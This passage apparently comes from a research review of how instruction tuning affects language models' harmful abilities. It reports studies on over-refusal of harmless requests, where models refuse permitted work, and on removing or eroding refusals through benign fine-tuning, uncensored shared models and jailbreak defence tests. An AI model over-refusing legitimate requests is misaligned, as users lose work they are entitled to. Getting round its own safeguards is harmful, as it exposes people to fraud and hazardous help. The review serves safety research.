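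Models with similar knowledge often differed in how well they defended it. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same average knowledge score, but scored 89.9 and 60.2 for defence. Across the twelve models, the correlations between knowledge, defence and severity ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With so few models, only a strong correlation would have been significant.

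Severity varied little between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44.0% of the chemistry questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 79.5%, but their average severity scores over both subjects were 69.6 and 72.8. Extra knowledge may not improve answers to these requests much. Many were technical questions with legitimate uses, and every model complied with at least 77% of them, so an old model may have been able to answer them adequately.

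Another possible explanation is that the main grader, a small language model called GPT-4o mini, could not distinguish good harmful answers from mediocre ones. Three human experts scored 50 of the same answers an average of 18.4 points lower, and the correlation between their scores and the grader's was 0.63. GPT-4o mini also gave the GPT family higher scores than other language-model graders did. That bias should affect GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5 alike, so it does not explain why their scores were so close, but imprecise grading might.

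In each of the three families with several releases, the newest model gave more severe answers than the oldest. The increase was 8.6 points for Claude and about 3 points for both GPT and DeepSeek. These models differ in size, original training data and every later stage of training, so the increases cannot be attributed to instruction tuning. Some of the defence scores probably also reflect a separate filter that blocked responses. Three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of the conversational turns, and Jin and colleagues counted these empty responses as successful defences.

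### Scam emails

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, chose five scams from a US government list, including fake concert tickets and a lottery win. Five models each wrote ten emails for every scam, and three people rated how convincing each email was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Instruction-tuned? | Relative size | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
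| ChatGPT | Yes | Large | 4.42 |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | Large | 4.31 |
| text-ada-001 | Yes | Small | 2.26 |
| GPT2-XL | No | Small | 1.94 |
| davinci (the original GPT-3) | No | Large | 1.66 |

All three tuned models did better than both untuned ones, as one would expect if tuning improves scam emails, but the models also differ in other ways. ChatGPT is larger than GPT2-XL and came out years later, with more and newer training data. Despite their similar names, text-davinci-003 and davinci also differ in more than tuning, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model. The large gap between them could come from the better base model, the tuning or both.

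The small tuned model is more informative because it got higher ratings than davinci despite being far smaller, so size cannot explain its lead. The difference is 0.60 points, more than three times the standard error calculated as if all the ratings were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because three people rated each email and there were only five scams, so the ratings are not quite independent.

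In a second test, the models wrote investment scams aimed at particular people, such as someone with sudden medical debt. The small tuned model again scored slightly higher for convincingness (2.28) than GPT2-XL (2.17) and davinci (2.01). Kang and colleagues suspect that its tuning helped, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even a clear lead would not prove that tuning had made the small model better at writing scams. One of GPT2-XL's printed samples for the ticket scam contains no scam. It tells the reader to email Alice, the intended victim, for tickets. The raters may have marked the untuned models down for not doing the task, and a few examples in the prompt might have led to much better emails. This would also explain why davinci did no better than GPT2-XL, which has about a hundredth of its parameters.

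A fairer comparison would have matched text-ada-001 with ada, the untuned model of the same size, and given ada some examples. The five models are now obsolete, and today's systems write far better emails, but comparing models is still difficult for the same reason. A current chatbot differs from an older one in many ways, several of which could explain why it writes better scam emails.

### Offensive text on request

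OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, avoids most of this problem because every version started from GPT-3. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 first on answers written by people and then with reinforcement learning on people's preferences. During training, the people who wrote and ranked answers prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request might be harmful.

The researchers gave each version 5,000 sentence openings to complete. In some runs they added no instruction, in some they asked for respectful language, and in others they asked for the most biased and offensive language possible. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

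| Version | No instruction | Asked to be respectful | Asked to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After tuning on written answers only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT, after reinforcement learning | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when both were asked to be respectful, and much more toxic when both were asked to be offensive. Instruction tuning had made the model more responsive to both kinds of request, as one would expect if instruction tuning does not separate useful instructions from harmful ones.

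However, the increase appeared only after reinforcement learning. The version tuned on written answers, which is instruction tuning in the strict sense, was less toxic than GPT-3 even when asked to be offensive. This may not be a sign of safety, because raters found that its completions followed on from the prompts less well than those of the other versions, and OpenAI suggests it may have produced very short or broken text.

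The difference also depended on model size, but it did not grow steadily with size. At 1.3 billion parameters, InstructGPT was hardly more toxic on request than GPT-3 (0.263 against 0.250). At 6 billion, it was about twice as toxic (0.512 against 0.261), a bigger difference than at 175 billion.

The training probably did not teach InstructGPT how to be offensive. GPT-3 had already learned from a huge amount of internet text, which contains plenty of insults, and it had not been trained to refuse. More likely, the instruction had little effect on GPT-3's output. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make a model more likely to produce harmful text on request, but weak evidence that the text itself is better, because a toxicity score does not measure whether hateful text would persuade anyone.

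Later chatbots are trained to refuse such requests and usually do. The Llama and Qwen results suggest that this training protects against harmful output only while the model keeps refusing, and even training on harmless data can weaken its refusals.

### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability, provides some of the strongest evidence that better models are generally more dangerous. This doesn't necessarily mean that instruction tuning makes models more dangerous, even though it makes them better.

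They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results along which the models differ most. They then ranked the models by this score and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

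$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 (or 100%) if the rankings are identical and −1 (or −100%) if one is the reverse of the other.

One of the benchmarks was WMDP, the same set of questions that Dombrowski and colleagues later used. Ren and colleagues reversed its scale so that, as on their other safety benchmarks, a higher score meant a safer model, in this case one with less hazardous knowledge. The correlations with general capability were −87.5% for biosecurity, −81.1% for chemical security and −86.0% for cybersecurity, so more capable models tended to have more hazardous knowledge. The correlations with the amount of computation used in training were about as strong.

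These figures don't measure what instruction tuning contributed. In the following invented example, tuning adds nothing to the hazardous knowledge of any of the four models.

| Invented model | General capability after tuning | Hazardous accuracy before tuning | Hazardous accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 35% | 35% |
| Q | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| R | 60 | 65% | 65% |
| S | 75 | 80% | 80% |

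Model S ranks first for capability and last for safety on the reversed scale, while model P ranks last for capability and first for safety. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so their squares add up to 20, and the correlation is $1 - 120/60 = -1$, or −100%. Tuning had no effect on this result. The models differ because their original training gave some more knowledge of every kind.

Suppose instead that tuning had added ten percentage points to every model's hazardous accuracy. The ranking and the correlation would be the same. A correlation across tuned models is therefore compatible with tuning having a large effect or none. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to subtract each base model's accuracy from that of its tuned version.

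The real data has the same problem, because all 26 chat models were tuned. Ren and colleagues also analysed 27 base models, and their results generally did not change much. Tuning isn't needed to explain a relationship that also appears among untuned models. More training on more text is a simpler explanation, since a model that learns a lot of biology will probably learn some hazardous biology too.

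General capability was a much poorer guide to how well refusals held up. On three tests in which people or programs tried to get past a model's refusals, the correlations with capability were between −28% and −43%. This fits more recent results from Jin and colleagues, who found that models with the same knowledge could have very different defences. The newest models in their study also had more knowledge of biology and chemistry than the oldest in the same families, so the link between progress and potentially hazardous knowledge seems to have continued into 2026.

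### New ability or easier access to existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether tuning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to use. Much of the evidence concerns harmless tasks, but the answer matters for harmful ones. If tuning adds no abilities, anyone who publishes a capable base model has already made nearly all of its harmful abilities available, and holding back the tuned version would hinder only people who cannot write good prompts. If tuning does add abilities, the tuned version is more dangerous even when used by people who can write good prompts.

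The disagreement is easier to follow with a little notation. Let $q_0$ be the quality of a base model's output when it receives a plain request, $q_k$ its quality when the prompt also contains $k$ worked examples, and $q_T$ the quality of the tuned model's output from a plain request. The total gain from tuning splits into two parts:

$$q_T - q_0 = (q_k - q_0) + (q_T - q_k)$$

The part $q_k - q_0$ is what the base model could already do with some help. The remainder, $q_T - q_k$, might be new ability.

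In FLAN's results on French translation, worked examples alone gave the base model nearly all of the gain that instruction tuning did, but on long film reviews an example gave it less than half. The rest of the gain is best treated as an upper limit on new ability, because more or better examples might have helped the base model further.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues' tuned models solved none of the unfamiliar tasks that the base models failed even when given examples, which supports the view that tuning only makes existing abilities easier to use. For harmful tasks, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that base models given examples can produce text about as harmful as text from models tuned for malicious purposes.

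InstructGPT provides some of the better evidence on the other side. On ordinary requests from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to untuned GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. OpenAI also found that the training raised these ratings more than making the model a hundred times larger did.

Yet InstructGPT showed no such advantage on standard language tests. On eight tests where OpenAI gave both models examples, the largest InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on four and lower on four. Its French translation was worse, scoring 36.8 to GPT-3's 39.9. The training seems to have made the model better at producing writing that people like, but not at language tasks in general.

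People's preferences may not reflect a model's ability. Raters may have liked InstructGPT's tone or how closely it followed instructions, and a base model with better examples might have matched both. This is a reasonable concern for a chemistry problem, which has a right answer, but less so for a fraudulent email, which depends heavily on a convincing tone. A model that writes in a way people prefer may well have become better at fraud, even if it has learned nothing new about the world.

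This suggests that tuning, particularly with human preferences, improves harmful writing more than hazardous knowledge. The evidence is indirect, because the preference ratings are for ordinary requests and the models that wrote the scam emails differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of tuning. Still, this pattern agrees with the prediction from gradients that tuning helps most on harmful tasks that resemble ordinary ones.

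Reinforcement learning may also have changed the answer since these experiments. In ordinary instruction tuning, a model learns to imitate answers written by others. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts and learns from the ones that score well, so it could in principle become better than those written answers. Kim and colleagues trained a base model this way, and its average score on tests of instruction following doubled. The gain could reflect new ability, easier access to ability the model already had, or both.

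A direct test on harmful tasks would need a tuned model that does not refuse. The obvious way to get one is to remove a released chatbot's refusals, but this can bias the result. The short retraining that Dombrowski and colleagues used made Llama's ordinary answers noticeably worse. If it also made Llama's fraudulent emails worse, the test would underestimate how much instruction tuning had helped.

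## Instruction tuning without refusals in the data

Leaving refusals out of the tuning data is another way to get a tuned model that does not refuse. When every instruction in the data comes with a helpful answer, each example makes a helpful opening more probable after an instruction and other openings, including "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", less probable. The model will therefore usually answer a request for a fraudulent email too, even though nobody trained it on anything harmful.

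*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) recommends adding refusals to instruction-tuning data to make models safer, while *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun et al., 2023) recommends removing them to improve performance. If refusals do lower performance, a model tuned without them could be better at harmful tasks as well as more willing to do them.

### A few hundred safety examples

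Bianchi and colleagues tuned the base models Falcon 7B and Meta's LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B. They trained every version on the same 20,000 general-purpose examples from Alpaca, plus between zero and 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took questions that people had used to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned these into instructions and wrote a safe response to each, usually a refusal.

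Bianchi and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B without safety examples, read its responses to 50 malicious instructions, and judged 44 of them unsafe. Guanaco, another openly available model, gave 24 unsafe responses out of 50. They think Guanaco's tuning data happened to include some refusals.

The version without safety examples tended to give a safe answer when the researchers asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it still produced harmful text when they instructed it to argue for the same claim.

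Adding 100 safety examples lowered the average harmfulness score, and adding 500 to 1,000, still less than 5% of the data, lowered it substantially. The automatic grader that produced these scores also rated harmless answers as harmful, but scores from a retrained grader without this fault followed the same pattern. The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

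The next table gives LLaMA 7B's scores on ordinary tasks. The first three tests use multiple-choice or yes/no questions. The last score is the share of requests for which ChatGPT preferred the model's written answer to one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

| Safety examples added | BoolQ (reading) | OpenBookQA (science) | PIQA (physical common sense) | AlpacaEval (written answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
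| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The safety examples had almost no effect on the first three tests. The AlpacaEval scores vary more, but they come from only 300 requests, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Bianchi and colleagues also argue that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it is to make it produce harmful content. Their experiment does not test this, because all the versions had the same general training. The LLaMA version trained without safety examples is close to the model a direct test would need, but the researchers did not compare the quality of its harmful answers with the quality of untuned LLaMA's.

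### Refusals of harmless requests

When tuned with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B treated more than half of 50 harmless test questions as harmful. The questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", were worded like harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the tuning data contained too few harmless requests of this kind.

For example, suppose the word "shoot" appears in 40 harmful requests in the tuning data, all refused, and in two harmless requests, both answered helpfully. A model that relied on the word alone would predict a refusal 95% of the time (40 out of 42). If developers add 38 more harmless requests containing "shoot", only half of the requests with that word are refused, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence to predict the responses well.

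Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, tried this remedy on a large scale. They generated about 15,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, each with an answer that helps with the harmless reading and warns about the harmful one. They tuned base models with and without 1,300 of these examples, alongside 12,000 from the open collection published with *Tulu 3* (2024), which already contains safety data. For Llama 3 8B, including the new examples raised the share of useful answers to similar harmless requests from 57% to 99%. On a test from other researchers, the share rose only from 45% to 65%, so the remedy worked less well on requests of a different kind.

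The balance between refusals and other examples also matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model that refused nearly twice as many harmless requests after its developers added refusals but no general examples. General examples had fallen from about 49% of the data to 10.6%. This comparison used only 34 harmless prompts, but the developers also ran a more careful test that varied only the share of general examples. As that share increased, excessive refusals fell until it reached 50% and rose again at 60%, while safety began to decline at 40%.

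Training on refusals alone gives the worst results. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), this training made five models refuse at least 80% of harmless requests within 30 training steps. Mixing in helpful answers worked much better. With the mixtures the researchers selected, the models refused about 90% to 93% of harmful requests, but they also refused 14.0% to 22.6% of harmless ones.

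Models from large commercial developers also refuse harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues gave their collection of harmless requests to 29 released models in 2025, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. Neither a model's size nor its general ability predicted how often it complied. The test overstates how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use, because the researchers kept only requests that at least one model had refused while they were building the collection.

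### Removing refusals to improve performance

Bekbayev and colleagues wanted to remove refusals from the tuning data, partly because models refused too often. They thought that most refusals tell the user nothing useful and that many respond to requests that were not inappropriate. They combined conversations from GoatChat, a chatbot app, with the data used to tune Guanaco, then removed the refusals, which made up about a third of the total. They tuned one copy of LLaMA 2 7B on the full data and another on the reduced data.

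| Test | Untuned LLaMA 2 7B | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The model tuned without refusals did better on all four tests. Bekbayev and colleagues conclude that refusals act like poison in the data and report relative losses of 4% to 33%. The largest figure, from HumanEval, is the least reliable, because the two tuned models solved 15 and 20 of the test's 164 problems, and a difference of five could easily be chance.

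On HumanEval and DROP, the untuned model did better than both tuned ones. Removing the refusals recovered only about 60% of the loss from tuning. Perhaps tuning itself lowered the scores, and tuning on a smaller dataset lowered them less. That can't explain MMLU, where tuning on the full data barely lowered the score and tuning on the reduced data clearly raised it. Something in the removed third of the data seems to have kept the model from improving on that test.

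Refusals may not have been the cause. The removed conversations may have differed from the rest in subject, length or quality. The researchers could have checked this by tuning another copy after removing a random third of the data, but they report no such control. They also tested only one size of model. A model that has learned to refuse many requests might also evade some test questions, and part of the lower score would then reflect unwillingness rather than lack of ability.

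The paper doesn't report a safety measure either, so it doesn't show how much more often the model complied with harmful requests after refusals were removed from the training data.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Safety examples made up at most about 9% of Bianchi and colleagues' data, while the answers Bekbayev and colleagues removed were about a third of theirs. A few refusals may barely affect a model's performance, while a very large number, many of them unnecessary, may damage it substantially.

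### Later evidence on the cost of refusals

Later work mostly supports the view that a model can learn to refuse without losing much ability. *Tulu 3* removed the safety data from its tuning mixture, much as Bekbayev and colleagues had done, and found that most other skills stayed about the same.

Safety data can also be a small part of a large mixture. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples for OLMo 3. CoCoNot, one of its safety collections, supplies 10,957 of them, or about 0.5%. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench was down to 3.0% after instruction tuning and slightly higher by the end of training.

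In a more controlled test, Zhang and colleagues tuned five base models on 12,000 worked reasoning problems, with and without 1,300 of their cautious answers to requests that sound harmful. Each cell in the table gives the score without the cautious answers, then with them.

| Base model | Safe responses on SORRY-Bench (%) | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 78.22, 97.11 | 36.56, 36.00 | 33.36, 33.18 |
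| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.11, 97.11 | 34.80, 32.60 | 24.10, 26.88 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.00, 97.78 | 49.23, 49.35 | 42.76, 46.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.44, 96.67 | 76.10, 75.10 | 91.88, 90.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.89, 97.78 | 66.60, 66.67 | 81.35, 82.54 |

The cautious answers made all five models much safer, and their effect on ability was small and inconsistent. Without them, the larger models gave fewer safe responses than the smaller ones. This might mean more capable models carry out harmful instructions more readily. However, the models come from different families, and a small model's failed attempt may sometimes have counted as safe.

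The safety scores probably overstate how safe the models are. A response that engages with a request but avoids harmful content counts as safe if the request is harmful and as useful if the request is harmless. A model could therefore score well on both measures by answering everything cautiously.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a much larger drop in performance. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length, on 1,000 short refusals. Its average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.40 to 32.49, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. When they instead used 1,000 safety examples with long reasoning, the average score fell only to 56.31, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

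This is a real loss, but the training contained no ordinary tasks. The short refusals also shared the same brief reasoning, which may have taught the model to reason less about everything. The result is a good reason not to add refusals this way, but it provides little evidence about the effect of mixing them into instruction tuning.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, do mix safety examples with reasoning problems, and they also try to prevent the two from interfering. They use the approximation that predicts how a training step on one example affects another task. Let $g_s$ be the gradient from the safety examples, $g_r$ the gradient from the reasoning problems and $\eta$ the step size. The safety part of a training step then costs reasoning about:

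$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

When the inner product is negative, so that reasoning would get worse, the method replaces the safety gradient with the closest one that does not conflict:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

Here $\|g_r\|^2$ is the inner product of $g_r$ with itself. For example, if $g_s = (2, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 2)$, their inner product is −2 and $\|g_r\|^2$ is 4, so the corrected safety gradient is $(2, 0)$, whose inner product with $g_r$ is zero. The model still learns from the first component of the safety gradient, but the correction removes the second, which would have harmed its reasoning. To remove less of the safety gradient, the researchers choose reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with it.

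In tests on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues improved safety and reduced excessive refusals without weakening general reasoning, but the correction protects only the abilities that the reasoning problems exercise.

Other papers still report small losses in performance from safety training. Refusal training in *PsychoSafe* (2026) lowered a model's MMLU score by about 4 percentage points, though it raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by about 3. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes giving up some benchmark performance for safety in a small model for phones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the available remedies reduce the loss but don't quite eliminate it.

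Leaving refusals out of the tuning data seems to make a model much more likely to attempt harmful tasks but only slightly better at them, if at all. The ability scores all come from ordinary tasks, so the effect on ability at harmful tasks is an inference.

### Shared models without refusals

Anyone can tune a base model on data without refusals and publish the result. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" language models by July 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That is less than 2% of the more than 700,000 language models on the site.

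About three quarters of these were compressed copies of other models, so most were not separate cases of tuning without refusals. The list also includes base models such as Mistral 7B, which had no refusals to remove. The researchers found 161 datasets from which people had removed refusals and similar content, and linked 183 models to them.

The true number is probably higher than 183, because only 637 of the models listed their training data. The other 454 had trained on openly harmful material. If the same proportions held for all 1,620 models that the researchers attributed to training or fine-tuning, about 465 would have come from data without refusals. The number that started from base models is smaller, because some started from aligned models, and further training can weaken the refusals those models already had.

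These models comply more often. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to a sample of 84 uncensored models, which answered 69% on average, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. They counted any response without a familiar refusal phrase as an answer, even if it was useless. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which found 8,608 repositories of modified models, reports a similar difference, with compliance rates of 80.0% for 20 modified models and 19.2% for unmodified ones.

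10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs attributes the increase mainly to a tool that removes refusals from finished models, so it is not evidence that tuning without refusals became more common. The counts are approximate because a language model classified the entries and nobody checked a sample by hand.

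Finding out what people do with these models is even harder. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that they run on users' own computers, where developers cannot monitor them.

The searches also relied heavily on words such as "uncensored" in a model's name or description, so they would miss many models whose developers used tuning data without refusals but never meant to remove safeguards. For example, after Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B only on reasoning problems, it gave safe responses to just a third of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests.

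## How harmless training data can weaken refusals

Companies often adapt an aligned model to their own needs by training it further, for instance on customer-service conversations. This is called benign fine-tuning when the data has no harmful content. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that many of a model's refusals do not survive benign fine-tuning.

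The researchers fine-tuned two aligned models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers can train through a paid service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has open weights. They used Alpaca and a similar collection called Dolly for both models, and also used LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of instructions about images, for Llama. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

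| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rate of harmful answers rose in all five cases. When Llama was trained on the Alpaca data, the rate went from 1 of 330 answers to 53 of 330. Fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning were among the categories where refusals weakened most consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training covered some categories less well than others. They also found that people who set out to remove a model's refusals could remove them far more thoroughly than training on harmless data does.

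Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. All the training data was harmless, yet the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

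Any single compliance rate is only approximate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that safety scores could change substantially with the random seed used in training or the amount of randomness used in generating answers. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, and the resulting compliance rates typically differed by about 5 points, and in one case by 26.

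### Which harmless examples do the damage

The gradient formula can rank harmless training examples by their similarity to harmful ones, which offers a way to find the examples responsible. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tried this with a simplified version of *LESS*, Xia and colleagues' method for choosing training data. (Luxi He is not the He who studied the order of training examples.) They also compared the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text.

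Each method selected the 100 harmless examples closest to a few known harmful ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on each set and then given 520 harmful requests, and GPT-3.5 graded its answers. The table shows the harmful compliance rate, averaged over five training runs. The rate was 0% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
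| 100 examples with the closest representations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples with the closest gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The selected Alpaca examples weakened refusals about as much as 100 openly harmful examples, which produced a compliance rate of 65.8%. They also weakened refusals in models that had not been used to select them. For example, Llama-3-8B's compliance rate was 25.9% after training on random examples and 57.0% after training on those with the closest representations.

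This is the closest thing to a test of the similarity account on harmful requests, and it broadly supports the account. Harmless data weakens refusals more when it is closer to harmful data, by a measure that doesn't consider what the data is about. But the model had refused every request before this training, and a hundred harmless examples are very unlikely to have taught it how to do the harmful tasks, so the test mainly concerns willingness rather than ability.

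However, the simplest version of the gradient measure wrongly predicted that the examples farthest from the harmful ones would be the safest. The 100 farthest examples in Alpaca raised compliance to 53.1%, slightly more than the closest ones did (46.6%). On Dolly the gap was much larger, with 47.9% for the farthest examples and 4.9% for the closest. He, Xia and Henderson suspect that refusals are also affected by something about the examples that the measure misses. An example may therefore make refusals less likely even if it has little in common with harmful answers.

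The gradient results in the table come from a refined measure that also accounts for safe answers. It ranked Alpaca's examples sensibly, and the 100 it ranked safest led to a compliance rate of only 3.8%. On Dolly, however, the examples it ranked safest led to a rate of 17.5%, about twice that for random ones. The five runs varied a lot, so this difference may be due to chance, but the measure is clearly better at finding dangerous examples than at guaranteeing safe ones.

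The average gradient similarity to the harmful examples was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school mathematics problems and about −0.04 for random examples. The formula would therefore predict that training on random examples makes harmful answers less probable, but it raised compliance from 0% to 13.0%. The formula may thus rank datasets correctly and still be wrong about whether a particular dataset is safe.

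Many of the examples that the two methods selected were lists or mathematics problems. To see whether the format mattered, the researchers trained on 100 lists picked at random from Alpaca, which raised compliance to 39.4%, and then on 100 mathematics questions, which raised it to 56.3%. Rewriting the answers in 100 ordinary Alpaca examples as lists raised compliance from 13.0% to 55.5%.

The mathematics result illustrates how hard it is to predict from a dataset's subject whether training on it will weaken refusals. GSM8K consists of harmless school word problems. After training on 100 of them chosen at random, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 41.0% of harmful requests, while its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 18.4% to 21.0%.

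Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about lists. They trained three aligned models on harmless data about medicine, programming, science and Singaporean culture, and tested each on 5,000 harmful questions. The medical data raised Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers from 4.4% to 15.3%. After another model rewrote the same medical answers in a structured, itemised format, training on them gave a rate of only 4.5%. For Mistral, the science data raised the rate from 16.0% to 46.7%, but the rewritten version lowered it to 12.2%. Rewriting helped in most cases, but with the programming data Qwen2's rate went from 3.2% to 5.7%.

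These findings may not contradict each other. An aligned Llama model rewrote the answers, so they may have been closer to what an aligned model would write anyway, and training on them would then have changed less. Alpaca's lists, by contrast, came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. "List" is probably too broad a category to predict much by itself.

Li and colleagues also found that refusals depended on how the data described the model. Thousands of answers in the Singaporean collection contained a phrase such as "as an AI", and models trained on them kept most of their refusals. Without those phrases, Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.1% to 39.3% in one comparison, though Qwen2's barely changed. Instructions to play a role, such as a medical professional, had mixed effects.

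### Learning to answer instead of refusing

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but didn't test them. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training that rewards helpfulness might directly weaken its caution. Two papers from late 2026 go further.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, examine the change each training example requires in a model's behavior. Suppose an aligned model wrongly refuses a harmless request because the wording sounds suspicious, and a developer trains it on a helpful answer to that request. The content is harmless, but the training teaches the model to replace a refusal with an answer, just as training on harmful data would. If the model learns this as a general habit, it may start answering harmful requests too.

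To test the idea, the researchers built datasets of harmless requests that an aligned model often refused, paired with ordinary helpful answers. A safety filter flagged none of the examples in their main dataset. They trained three models and had another model rate their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.82 after training on this kind of data, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

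A more controlled test used four sets of 100 examples. The sets had the same answers and differed only in how the requests were worded, which changed how often the model initially refused them.

| Requests refused before training | Average harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The more refusals the training had to overturn, the more harmful the model's later answers were. The training answers were the same in every run, so they cannot explain the trend, though each figure comes from a single run.

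However, a large change did not always weaken refusals. The model initially refused more than 90% of the harmless requests in two other datasets. After training on one, it answered 69% of harmful requests, but after training on the other, it answered only 5%. The results differed because the second dataset had a superficial regularity. The model could fit the data by learning to disregard that one feature, without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

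Developers who try to reduce needless refusals with data like that in *FalseReject* could also weaken refusals of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues' models became safer, but most of them started as base models that rarely refused, and the training answers included warnings. Training an already aligned model on helpful answers without warnings might make it less safe.

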